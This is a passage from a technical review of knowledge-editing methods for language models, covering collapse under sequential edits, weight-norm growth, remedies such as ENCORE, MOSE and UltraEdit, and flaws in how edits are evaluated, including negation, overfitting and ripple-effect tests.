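| After the second edit | $(0.6,-0.8)$ | 0.6 | −1 |
| Both edits solved together | $(1,-1)$ | 1 | −1 |

The second edit is exact, but it undoes 40% of the first because the keys overlap. It also needed a change of −2 instead of −1, because the first edit had moved the output for $(1,2)$ from 0 to 1. Solving for both requests together avoids the conflict. Alternating between the two edits also converges on the joint solution, which probably helps explain why LocFT-BF's repeated passes over the dataset work so well.

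Outputs for ordinary keys drift too. When MEMIT runs repeatedly, its preservation term penalises only the latest change, so the drift from earlier edits becomes the new baseline. After $n$ updates, the squared length of the total weight change is

$$\Bigl\|\sum_i \Delta_i\Bigr\|^2 = \sum_i\|\Delta_i\|^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\langle\Delta_i,\Delta_j\rangle.$$

The objective for a single edit limits the length of that edit's update but not its inner products with other updates. If 10,000 updates have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, their sum has length 100. If the average inner product between pairs is instead 0.01, the sum has length about 1,005. A shared component that is negligible for any pair of updates can therefore account for most of the sum's length.

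### Growing weights and shifting hidden states

In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 sequential edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and PMET. They tracked the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of each matrix. With all four methods, the norm of the edited matrices kept rising while the other matrices did not change, and scores on general tasks fell.

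The norms of a model's weight matrices can grow without harming it, as happened when other researchers trained Llama 2 7B further on code. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this growth was harmless because the norms of all the matrices grew together, whereas editing increases the norms of only a few.

After 2,000 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the hidden states had their usual size up to the edited layer but were about half their usual size by layer 40. To see whether their direction had changed too, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers on the unedited model to identify which of two layers a hidden state came from. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate on the unedited model, but on the edited model they began to fail right after the edited layer. After 2,000 edits, they assigned many hidden states to the wrong layer.

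A follow-up study, *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025), helps explain how a larger matrix can harm the rest of the network. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, the norms of the edited matrices had grown to more than ten times their original size with MEMIT and to twice their size with AlphaEdit. Because the hidden state is a running sum, larger outputs from the edited layers outweigh the contributions of the others. Layer 8's share of the combined length of everything added to the sum rose from about 1% to 7% with AlphaEdit and to almost 40% with MEMIT. MEMIT's five edited layers together supplied 85%.

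In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the direction of a change matters as well as its size. They split each matrix into singular components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. Keeping only the strongest components, which made up 5% of the total strength, recovered about 63% of Llama 3's performance on general tasks. Random changes of equal size did far more damage along the strong input directions than along the weak ones. During sequential editing with MEMIT, the strong directions gradually turned until some were almost at right angles to their original directions.

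### Measured losses of general ability

By 2024, researchers had found that ROME and MEMIT could ruin a model within a few hundred sequential edits, and AlphaEdit then extended the limit to about 3,000. Later measurements vary widely. Those below mostly use GLUE, a benchmark of short language tasks such as classifying a sentence's sentiment. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, applied edits one at a time, while Zhang and colleagues applied them in rounds of 100. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested edits that insert longer, unstructured text. Its tests included RECT, which discards the smallest weight changes, and MOSE, described below.

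| Model | Method | Edits | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 3,000 | Near zero | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 8,000 | Near zero | Zhang and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | MEMIT, AlphaEdit | 2,000 | Sharp decline | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RECT | 100 | Near zero | *ManiEdit* |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | MOSE | 500 | Near zero | *ManiEdit* |

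Guessing would score about 50% on most of these tasks, so a score near zero suggests that the model no longer produces valid answers.

AlphaEdit lasted much longer when edits were made 100 at a time, so that 8,000 edits took only 80 updates. The number of separate updates may matter as much as the number of facts, but implementation matters too. In a third study, AlphaEdit still had 90% reliability on Llama 3 8B after 4,000 single edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that methods began to decline at different points on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but all of them eventually did.

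### The same facts in one batch or in sequence

Liu and colleagues compared the two ways of applying the same 10,000 CounterFact edits. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits, both for the new facts and for general ability, on the model where sequential editing had failed by 2,000. (*The Mirage of Model Editing*, from 2025, likewise found that MEMIT did best with all requests in one batch, though one form of fine-tuning did best with one edit at a time.)

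They then showed that a sequence of updates can reproduce the batch solution exactly. Let $D_n$ be the total weight change after $n$ edits, and let $r_n$ be the change in output that edit number $n$ would need in the *original* model. The update is

$$D_n = D_{n-1} + (r_n - D_{n-1}k_n)\,k_n^{\top}A_n^{-1}, \qquad A_n = A_{n-1} + k_nk_n^{\top},$$

where $A_0$ is the weighted second-moment matrix of ordinary keys. The bracket subtracts what earlier edits have already contributed to the output for the new key. The matrix $A$ accumulates the earlier keys, so the update avoids their directions without storing each key separately.

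In the two-key example, with a negligible weight on ordinary keys, $k_2^{\top}A_2^{-1}$ is $(0, 0.5)$ and the bracketed term is −2. The second edit therefore changes $w$ by $(0,-1)$, which leaves the output for $(1,0)$ unchanged and gives the joint solution, $(1,-1)$.

Liu and colleagues also derive upper limits on how far the weight norm can grow after $t$ edits:

- If each update ignores earlier edits, its size has a fixed limit, so the limit on the total grows in proportion to $t$.
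- If $A$ includes the earlier keys but the bracket lacks its correction, the limit on each update shrinks like $1/t$, so the limit on the total grows like $\log t$.
- In the batch-equivalent method, the weight change is a sum of $t$ terms divided by a matrix that also grows in proportion to $t$, so the limit stays constant.

These limits assume that the required changes $r$ stay bounded, an assumption that fails close to collapse. When MEMIT used the earlier keys without the correction, the norm grew much faster than logarithmically at around 6,000 edits, and performance fell sharply at the same time. The theory therefore helps rank the methods but does not predict when one will fail.

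The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT changed slowly on Qwen3 8B, with one edit per update:

| Dataset and number of edits | Reliability | Generality | Locality | General knowledge (MMLU) | Norm, first edited layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CounterFact, 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 | 170 |
| CounterFact, 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 212 |
| ZsRE, 1,000 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 38.2 | 73.5 | 168 |
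| ZsRE, 10,000 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 37.2 | 70.5 | 208 |

Locality on CounterFact was already low after 1,000 edits. The edits may not have caused all of this, since even unedited models score low on some strict tests, but the stable benchmark scores don't prove that locality was good.

The equivalence is exact only if the keys and required changes stay fixed, so the editor has to keep a copy of the original model to compute them. It also holds only for a single layer, or for several layers with independent objectives. In ordinary MEMIT, an edit to layer 4 changes the keys that enter layer 5.

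Matching the batch solution is also undesirable when a fact changes twice. If a country replaces its prime minister and later replaces the successor, the batch objective includes both answers for nearly the same key, and its solution is a compromise between them. To avoid this, the editor would have to remove the outdated edit's terms from the objective before adding those for the new edit.

### Stopping early and penalising growth

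ENCORE, the method Gupta and colleagues propose in their follow-up study, makes two changes to MEMIT. The first is to end the search for each target as soon as the new answer is the most likely token in every context used for the search. Unedited Llama 3 8B assigns an average probability of 0.49 to facts it can recall, but MEMIT raised the probability of edited facts to 0.77. Stopping early lowered this to 0.41 and cut the editing time by 61%.

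ENCORE also adds a penalty on the size of the weight change, with weight $\lambda_n$:

$$\Delta = RK^{\top}\bigl(KK^{\top} + \lambda_p K_0K_0^{\top} + \lambda_n I\bigr)^{-1}.$$

AlphaEdit already has a penalty of this kind. Here it also limits changes in directions that the sampled keys rarely use, where MEMIT's preservation term has little effect. These are the results after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, by the lenient standard:

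| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| MEMIT, stopping early | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT, norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| ENCORE | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| AlphaEdit, stopping early | 88.4 | 82.1 | 56.5 |

MEMIT scored about 50% on this test, which is what a ruined model gets. ENCORE kept performance on six general tasks close to the original model's throughout, which supports the idea that norm growth causes some of the harm. But the penalty limits every kind of weight change, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of norm growth from the other effects of large updates. Early stopping alone brought AlphaEdit about level with ENCORE on these three measures.

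Zhang and colleagues instead filter each update after MEMIT or another method computes it. Their method, REVIVE, removes every component of the update that reads from or writes to the strongest singular directions of the original matrix. Llama 3 kept 86% of its GLUE performance after 10,000 edits, on average across the methods they combined with REVIVE. On GPT-J, the norm of one edited matrix rose from 106 to 163 with REVIVE, compared with 20,947 with MEMIT alone.

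### Multiplying instead of adding

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, prevent norm growth by construction. Their method, MOSE, replaces $W$ with $RW$, where $R$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that it only rotates or reflects vectors. Since $R^{\top}R = I$,

$$\|RW\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(W^{\top}R^{\top}RW) = \operatorname{tr}(W^{\top}W) = \|W\|^2.$$

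The singular values also stay the same, and so does the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest nonzero one. To find the orthogonal matrix $R$, MOSE puts the current outputs for ordinary and edited keys into a matrix $A$ and the desired outputs into $B$, then minimises $\|RA - B\|^2$. If $BA^{\top}$ has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, then $R = UV^{\top}$ minimises this error.

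After 4,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, MOSE had 98.9% reliability, 98.6% generality and 89.7% locality, compared with 90.2%, 82.6% and 78.3% for AlphaEdit. Xu and colleagues report that MOSE kept 95.7% of the models' general abilities.

However, keeping the norm constant is not enough to protect a model. A random rotation also preserves the norm, but it would disrupt everything the layer sends to later layers. MOSE's protection must therefore come largely from including ordinary keys in the objective. The constraint also limits the possible edits, because a rotation cannot change the length of an output. It could not map $(1,1)$ to $(1,3)$, as the ROME example required. *ManiEdit* measured a collapse within 500 edits, which suggests that MOSE's stability on short facts may not carry over to longer text. However, *ManiEdit* presents a competing method, which kept accuracy within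 one or two points of the original.

### Updating the scale as the model changes

UltraEdit, introduced by Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, needs neither a search for a target nor a subject in the prompt. It works on a batch of edits at a time:

1. For each edit, record the hidden state $h$ at the answer's position and the gradient $g$ of the loss there.
2. Update a running mean and standard deviation for every entry of $h$ and $g$, covering all edits so far.
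3. Use these to normalise both vectors, giving $\tilde h$ and $\tilde g$.
4. Set the desired change in output to $-\eta\,\|\tilde h\|^2\,\tilde g$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
5. Solve for the weight change with MEMIT's formula, but with the identity matrix in place of the weighted second moments of ordinary keys.

The running statistics keep the updates on a consistent scale as the hidden states and gradients drift. After 20,000 ZsRE edits, average reliability over three models was 84.5%. It was 36.2% without normalisation, and 1.1% when the researchers froze the statistics and let them become outdated.

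Gu and colleagues argue that normalisation makes the second-moment matrix close to the identity, and that UltraEdit therefore indirectly protects ordinary keys. This is doubtful, because scaling each entry separately does not remove correlations between entries, and the last step uses the unnormalised hidden states. The ablation is better evidence for the method than this derivation.

In the largest test, UltraEdit made two million edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 83.5% reliability and 79.1% generality. The model's general ability had hardly changed after 20,000 edits, but the researchers did not test it beyond that point.

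### Making each target smaller

Chen and colleagues proposed sparse targets in November 2026 to shrink the inner products in the sum at the start of this section. The extra penalty on each target raised the average loss on the new answer only from 0.0152 to 0.0161.

It also combines with other methods. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, adding it to AlphaEdit raised exact-match reliability from 86.8% to 99.2%, and the share of unrelated prompts with the same top token from 60.5% to 75.4%. Its advantage over MEMIT widened at 5,000 and 10,000 edits. All of these edits went into one batch, so the results are weak evidence about long sequences of edits. The batch-equivalent update might extend the benefit to sequences, since both methods compute each target separately.

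### Seeing collapse coming

The check that takes the least compute is to log the norm of the update and the denominator in ROME's formula, which lets an editor reject a single destructive edit before it takes effect. When *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used ROME to place China on the continent of Antarctica, with "China" as the first token of the prompt, both values were about a thousand times outside their normal range, and perplexity rose fiftyfold.

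Gradual collapse requires measurements after every round:

| Quantity to log | What happened around failure |
| --- | --- |
| Norm of each edited matrix, compared with unedited layers | Steady growth, then a surge as performance fell |
| Edited layers' share of the hidden state | Rose from a few percent to most of the total with MEMIT |
| Similarity of the strongest singular directions to the originals | Fell sharply, but only after performance had begun to drop |
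| Reliability of the earliest edits | Fell as later batches arrived |
| Perplexity on a fixed set of texts | Rose as performance on general tasks fell |
| Variety of words in generated text | Dropped when the model began repeating itself |

No single norm is a safe limit for every editing method. In Llama 3, the norms of the edited matrices grew more than tenfold with MEMIT but only doubled with AlphaEdit, and the model still lost general ability with AlphaEdit. A sudden change in the norm's growth rate is probably a better warning sign than any fixed size. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) supports this with a related measure of how evenly the directions of a matrix's weight vectors are spread. Each drop in editing performance coincided with rapid shifts in this measure.

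Some of these signals appear late. Zhang and colleagues made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. Performance began to fall quickly after round 10, but the similarity of the strongest directions, compared as a group, dropped sharply only after about round 15. Retesting the first batch of edits measures forgetting more directly.

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) proposed measuring perplexity after every edit, which takes less compute than running benchmarks. Perplexity can detect collapse but can miss subtler damage. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports such damage in models whose general capability held steady. Its main measure, the area under the risk–coverage curve, rises when a model's confidence becomes a worse guide to which of its answers are right. On CounterFact, this area rose by 0.107 after gentle low-rank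 edits and by 0.005 in a matched control. On Mistral 7B, it rose by 0.090, compared with 0.004 in the control. To catch this kind of damage, an editor also has to log the model's confidence on questions with known answers and check that wrong answers still receive lower confidence than right ones.

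## Testing whether the model has taken up the new fact

Even a single edit can fail when someone asks about the new fact in an ordinary way. *The Mirage of Model Editing* tests this with QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three public question-answering datasets. The researchers took the questions that a model answered wrongly, corrected each answer with a separate edit, and asked the question again. On Llama 2 7B, six methods averaged 96.8% reliability under the usual test but only 38.5% when the model answered freely. Across three models, the average fell from 95.6% to 38.9%.

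The average also fell on the older datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so harder questions explain little of the drop.

### How one answer can score 60% or zero

One of the study's examples is the question "Who wrote the song 'If I Were a Boy'?", whose correct answer is BC Jean and Toby Gad. The edited model begins with "Beyoncé". Under teacher forcing, the test software ignores this mistake and supplies the correct word before the model predicts the next one:

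| Words supplied so far | Model's next word | Correct word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Beyoncé | BC |
| BC | Jean | Jean |
| BC Jean | is | and |
| BC Jean and | Toby | Toby |
| BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad |

Three of the five words match, so the answer scores 60%. Without this help, the model writes "Beyoncé is the writer" and scores zero.

The usual test has three flaws besides teacher forcing. It gives credit for partial matches, and it cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, which hides anything the model would have written next. It also reuses the exact prompt from the edit, whereas real questions often come with other text, such as an instruction.

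To measure these effects, the researchers changed the test conditions on Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual test | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instruction added to the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
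| Another model judges the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| No cut to the correct length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes. Without the instruction, removing the cut lowered fine-tuning's score from 100% to 20.2%, probably because the instruction helps the model end its answer.

Edited models often give the correct answer and then keep generating text. One repeated the name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen several times, and another wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" when the answer was just the date. The editing loss covers only the words of the answer, so it doesn't train the model to stop unless the training example includes an end marker. Part of the final drop therefore occurs because models fail to stop, not because they lack the fact. For fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT, the 70% to 78% in the fourth row is probably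 a better estimate of how often the edit inserted the fact.

GRACE and WISE fell furthest. The researchers attribute this mainly to false text after a correct answer. That fits WISE's drop from 48.2% to 10.8%, but not GRACE's results in this table, since GRACE had already fallen to 0.3% before that text counted. The new format puts an instruction before the question and an answer label after it, which probably kept GRACE's gate closed. If so, the 41.2% that GRACE still scored under teacher forcing is roughly what a model without the edit would score.

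After 1,000 edits made one at a time, reliability in freely generated answers averaged 9.3% across all methods and models. Fine-tuning averaged 40.5%, while the other five methods averaged about 3%. GRACE left the answers to unrelated questions unchanged but gave the new answer only about 2% of the time.

Some later free-text results are much better. In the forward-replay comparison described earlier, MEMIT gave the exact new answer to 94.3% of CounterFact prompts after 2,000 edits in one batch. The low scores in the QAEdit study therefore depend on more than the methods themselves, and the prompt format and stopping rule probably account for much of the difference.

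### Prompts that deny the new fact

A model could pass even a free-answer test by writing "English" whenever Danielle Darrieux's name appears. To check for this, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited the model with either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" or the same sentence with "is not". They tested each edit with a prompt ending in "is" and another ending in "is not". "English" is the right answer only when the edit and the prompt both use "is" or both use "is not".

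They tried nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit, EMMET and PMET, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each run made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table shows how often Llama 3 gave exactly the new answer after editing with MEMIT:

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
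| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| WikiCounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

The other methods did little better. After ordinary edits on CounterFact with each of the nine methods, Llama 3 gave the new answer to 67–77% of the "is not" prompts, and Qwen gave it to 52–75%.

WikiCounterFact is an exception to Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. There, the "is not" prompts cut the rate to between 4% and 8% on Llama 3. With MEMIT, the new answer remained more probable than the old one on 80.3% of these prompts, so the edits still had some effect. It is unclear why this dataset differs.

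The experiment also lacks a baseline. Language models often handle negation poorly, so the original model might complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If it did so about 70% of the time, the edited model would be treating the new fact much as the original model treated the old one, and the failure would come from the model's poor handling of negation rather than from the edit.

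Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. With MEMIT on CounterFact, Llama 3 produced the new answer for 98.2% of edits but called the statement true for only 64.6%. For Qwen, the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%. On WikiCounterFact, none of the nine methods got Qwen to call more than 19% of the new facts true.

These results suggest that an edit can make a model complete a sentence with the new fact without making the fact available for other tasks. However, the scoring somewhat exaggerates the gap. It leaves out statements that the model labeled true both before and after the edit, but apparently counts those that changed from true to false as failures. The test also includes no false statements, so a model that always answered "true" would get a perfect score. This may explain why EMMET scored 74.1% on one dataset with Qwen, even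 though it produced the new answer for only 38.2% of the edits.

In a later study with similar results, *The Model Agreed, But Didn’t Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested edited models by having them assess facts for themselves in varied contexts. They found that editing methods often produce the desired output without replacing what the model had stored, which they call surface compliance. Repeated edits also left traces that made it harder to return the model to an earlier state.

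### Whether the objective is to blame

Liu and colleagues blame the editing objective, which they argue rewards a link between the subject and the new answer without requiring the model to use the words in between. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. In both cases, a small change that produces the desired output may work through a shortcut. They believe this problem is inherent in the locate-then-edit approach.

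The account is right that the search for the value never tests a denial, so a value can fully minimize the loss whatever its effect on the "is not" prompt. But the words in between do affect the search, because the network processes the whole prompt.

The choice of token probably matters at least as much. All nine methods edit at the last token of the subject's name. The key there is the same whatever words follow, so only the later layers can distinguish "is" from "is not".

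An edit at the end of the prompt could separate the two. Suppose the keys there are $(1, 0.5)$ for "is" and $(1, -0.5)$ for "is not". The simplest rank-one update shifts the output for "is not" by

$$\frac{1 - 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 60\%$$

of the shift for "is". At the subject's name, the figure is 100%. The objective is the same in both cases.

Liu and colleagues' experiment cannot separate these causes because all nine methods edit at the subject and none trains on a sentence together with its denial. Comparing these methods with other types gives better evidence.

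### When the new answer appears too often

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests edited models for overfitting with EVOKE, a benchmark of 1,489 edits. One edit changes the musician Spike Hughes's origin from London to Philadelphia. The tests then include another question about Hughes, such as his profession, and the same question about someone else, such as Max Mosley, and Philadelphia is the wrong answer to both.

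The table gives results for Llama 2 7B. "New answer" is its average probability, and "correct wins" is how often the correct answer is more probable than the new one:

| Method | Same subject, other question: new answer | Correct wins | Other subject, same question: new answer | Correct wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 0.7 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 82.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.7 | 46.1 | 23.1 | 18.8 |
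| ROME | 21.8 | 45.6 | 2.1 | 81.1 |
| MEMIT | 39.1 | 23.4 | 3.9 | 78.1 |
| MEMIT with LTI | 9.1 | 47.6 | 2.2 | 80.3 |

ROME and MEMIT attach the new answer mainly to the subject, and hardly change answers to the same question about other people. Fine-tuning attaches it to both the subject and the question. MEND, the learned editor, does the same on GPT-J, where it raised the new answer's average probability to 12% for the same subject and 13% for other subjects. ROME had the largest effect on GPT-J's answers to other questions about the edited subject, raising the new answer's probability from 0.6% to 54%.

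All these methods reward the new answer on the edit prompt, and all make it too likely on other prompts. This supports Liu and colleagues' point that the objective leaves room for shortcuts. But the methods make errors on different inputs, which suggests that the choice of token largely determines what triggers the new answer.

The choice of training prompts also affects overfitting. Zhang and colleagues added five true facts about the same subject to MEMIT's search for its target, which improved the scores on every overfitting test. Part of the gain on one test probably came from its similarity to the added facts. Replacing the edit prompt with paraphrases improved only the score on reworded prompts. Paraphrases add more prompts with the same answer but none for which that answer is wrong.

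Limiting how much the weights change is a poor remedy. With a tight limit, fine-tuning Llama 2 hardly changed its answers to other questions, but the new answer scored higher than the old one on only 22% of rewordings. Editing up to 1,000 facts in one batch with MEMIT also made little difference, since each fact still had only a few training prompts.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, LTI, combines the usual loss with a form of representation matching. They run the unedited model with "Imagine that" and the new fact in front of the prompt. During the search for the value, two extra loss terms pull the edited model towards that run, one by comparing the subject's hidden state in a later layer and the other by comparing the final output probabilities. The search therefore aims to match a model that has the new fact in its prompt, as well as to give one word a high probability.

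On Llama 2, LTI cut the new answer's probability on other questions about the subject from 39.1% to 9.1%, while generality fell from 96.8% to 91.7%. A large problem remains, because the correct answer still won on fewer than half of these questions. (LTI also helps with questions that take several steps, which the next section covers.)

LTI helped much less with negation. In Liu and colleagues' test on Llama 3 and CounterFact, it lowered the rate of new answers after "is not" only from 69.4% to 66.9%. This makes sense because LTI's target comes from the ordinary prompt and gives no example of a denial. To test whether the training prompts or the choice of token is mainly at fault, researchers could add the "is not" prompt to the search, with a term that keeps the probability of "English" low after it. If the rate then fell sharply, the training prompts would be mainly at fault. If it stayed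 high, the choice of token would be the more likely cause.

### When the old answer comes back

An edited model can also return to its old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, placed three kinds of text before the edit prompt:

- a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer
- the old answer repeated several times
- a question that contains the old fact, such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?" after an edit that names IBM as its creator

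On the edit prompts alone, the methods in this table made the new answer more probable than the old one in every case. These are the rates at which Llama 3 8B gave the old answer again with the extra text:

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

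These rates probably overstate how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues kept only the cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already returned to the old answer. Their results do show that the problem exists and that it affects newer methods too.

They traced the effect to two places in the network. At the subject's name, the extra text weakened the signal for the new answer in the early and middle layers. At the end of the prompt, some attention heads in later layers added information about the old answer. Switching off the most influential heads after ROME edits lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36%, but raised the new answer's average probability only from 16% to 21%.

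ROME and MEMIT do not change attention weights, so a route to the old answer could survive in them. Xie and colleagues interpret the attention heads as carriers of the original knowledge. However, the extra text usually names the old answer, and attention heads can copy words from the prompt, so the heads may just be copying it. Repeating a third company's name instead would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model often answered with that name too, much of the effect would be copying.

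### A minimum set of tests

For someone judging the Darrieux edit, these results suggest at least the following tests:

| Test | Good result |
| --- | --- |
| The edit question and several rewordings, each with an ordinary instruction | The complete new answer, after which the model stops |
| "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" | Rarely "English" |
| True or false: her mother tongue is English; her mother tongue is French | True for English, false for French |
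| Other questions about Darrieux | The old answers, unless the edit should change them |
| The same question about Montesquieu and others | The old answers |
| The edit question after text that mentions French, and after text that mentions Italian | "English" both times |
| Unrelated questions and a general benchmark | Little change from before the edit |

The model should generate its answers without teacher forcing. Scoring each answer twice, once in full and once cut to the length of the correct answer, also helps distinguish a model that lacks the new fact from one that states it but fails to stop.

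Each test needs to compare the edited model with the original model, both with and without the new fact in the original model's prompt. If the original model also outputs "English" after "is not" when its prompt contains the new fact, the edit is probably not the cause of that error. For true-or-false questions, the original model's score on facts it can already recall indicates a realistic score for the edited model.

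The benchmark is needed even if the model passes every test of the new fact. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* argues that least-squares edits, such as MEMIT's, cannot in general avoid disturbing unrelated activations, and that the usual success and locality scores can miss this damage after a single edit.

Many edits can severely damage a model. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, three of five combinations of model and method fell to chance level on MMLU after 1,000 edits, while edit success remained at 100% and locality looked normal. A stable benchmark score doesn't rule out harm. Gentle low-rank training on Qwen2.5 7B left MMLU unchanged but made the model less selective about when to rely on a document over its own memory. The spread of its preference for the document over its memory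 shrank by 36% across unedited facts. Tests of a model that will answer from retrieved documents should therefore include accurate and inaccurate passages about unedited facts.

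## Consequences that should follow from an edit

In 2023 the footballer Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use this move to illustrate what they call ripple effects, the other facts that have to change along with an edited one. The edit request might contain only the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for" and the new answer, but it bears on all of these prompts:

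| Prompt | Wanted after the edit |
| --- | --- |
| The league Lionel Messi plays in is | Major League Soccer |
| Lionel Messi lives in | Probably the United States |
| The team Lionel Messi plays for is based in the state of | Florida |
| The team that Antonela Roccuzzo's husband plays for is | Inter Miami |
| An Argentine forward who plays for Inter Miami is | Lionel Messi |
| Lionel Messi was born in | Argentina, as before |

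### Why one changed key can miss them

A locate-then-edit method changes the output for the key at the end of "Lionel Messi". The reverse statement in the fifth row doesn't contain his name, so it probably needs its own edit, like the reversed sentence about the Space Needle.

The prompt about Roccuzzo doesn't contain Messi's name either. The model may internally identify him as her husband, but if it does so after the edited layer, the changed matrix has no effect on that step.

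The prompts about his league and his home do produce the edited key, but the search for the new value does not require later layers to get "Major League Soccer" from that value.

To answer the question about Florida, the model has to find the team, known as the bridge, and then recall where it is based. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) looked for these steps in Llama 3 8B, using two-step questions that the unedited model answered correctly. When they could detect the bridge at the end of the first part of the question, it appeared around layer 6 on average. It reached the end of the whole question around layer 13, and the final answer appeared around layer 19.

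MEMIT usually edits layers 4 to 8 of this model, which is too early to change a fact that the model looks up in the second step. A method that edits near the output, such as WISE, can miss a fact that the model has already used in the first step. Yao and colleagues' tests fit this account, since ROME did worse when the edited fact came second and WISE did worse when it came first.

### The benchmarks from 2023

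Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits with tests of their consequences. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The test questions cover Carminowe's siblings (the reverse statement), the professions of Prince's siblings, and the siblings of Prince when he is described as the founder of Paisley Park Records or called by his full name, Prince Roger Nelson. Other questions check that Tyka Nelson is still his sister and that his mother has not changed.

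Three editing methods, tried on five models, could change the fact itself but did poorly on most of these tests. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested edited models on questions that combine two to four facts. When GPT-J was edited to reflect real changes of fact, it recalled the edited facts almost perfectly under every method except fine-tuning, but its accuracy on the combined questions fell well below that of the unedited model. Accuracy recovered substantially when the model wrote out its reasoning, because each step then became a simple question about one fact. Editing more facts at once made the results worse.

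Later scores on these benchmarks are hard to compare across papers. RippleEdits counts only edits that first pass a check of the new fact, and in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) the number that passed ranged from 18 to 99 out of 100. So a method can get a good average on a small set of easy edits. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that editing a fact together with the other changed facts in its chain gives a 9.4% relative gain on MQuAKE over the best earlier method it tested. But it scores answers by the same lenient standard as CounterFact.

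Yao and colleagues required the model to generate the answer. These are their results for Llama 3 8B on a version of MQuAKE with invented changes:

| Method | Single facts in the chain | Combined question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 86.4 | 15.5 |
| MEMIT | 74.0 | 10.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.7 | 8.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 64.7 | 24.6 |
| CaKE | 90.1 | 57.1 |

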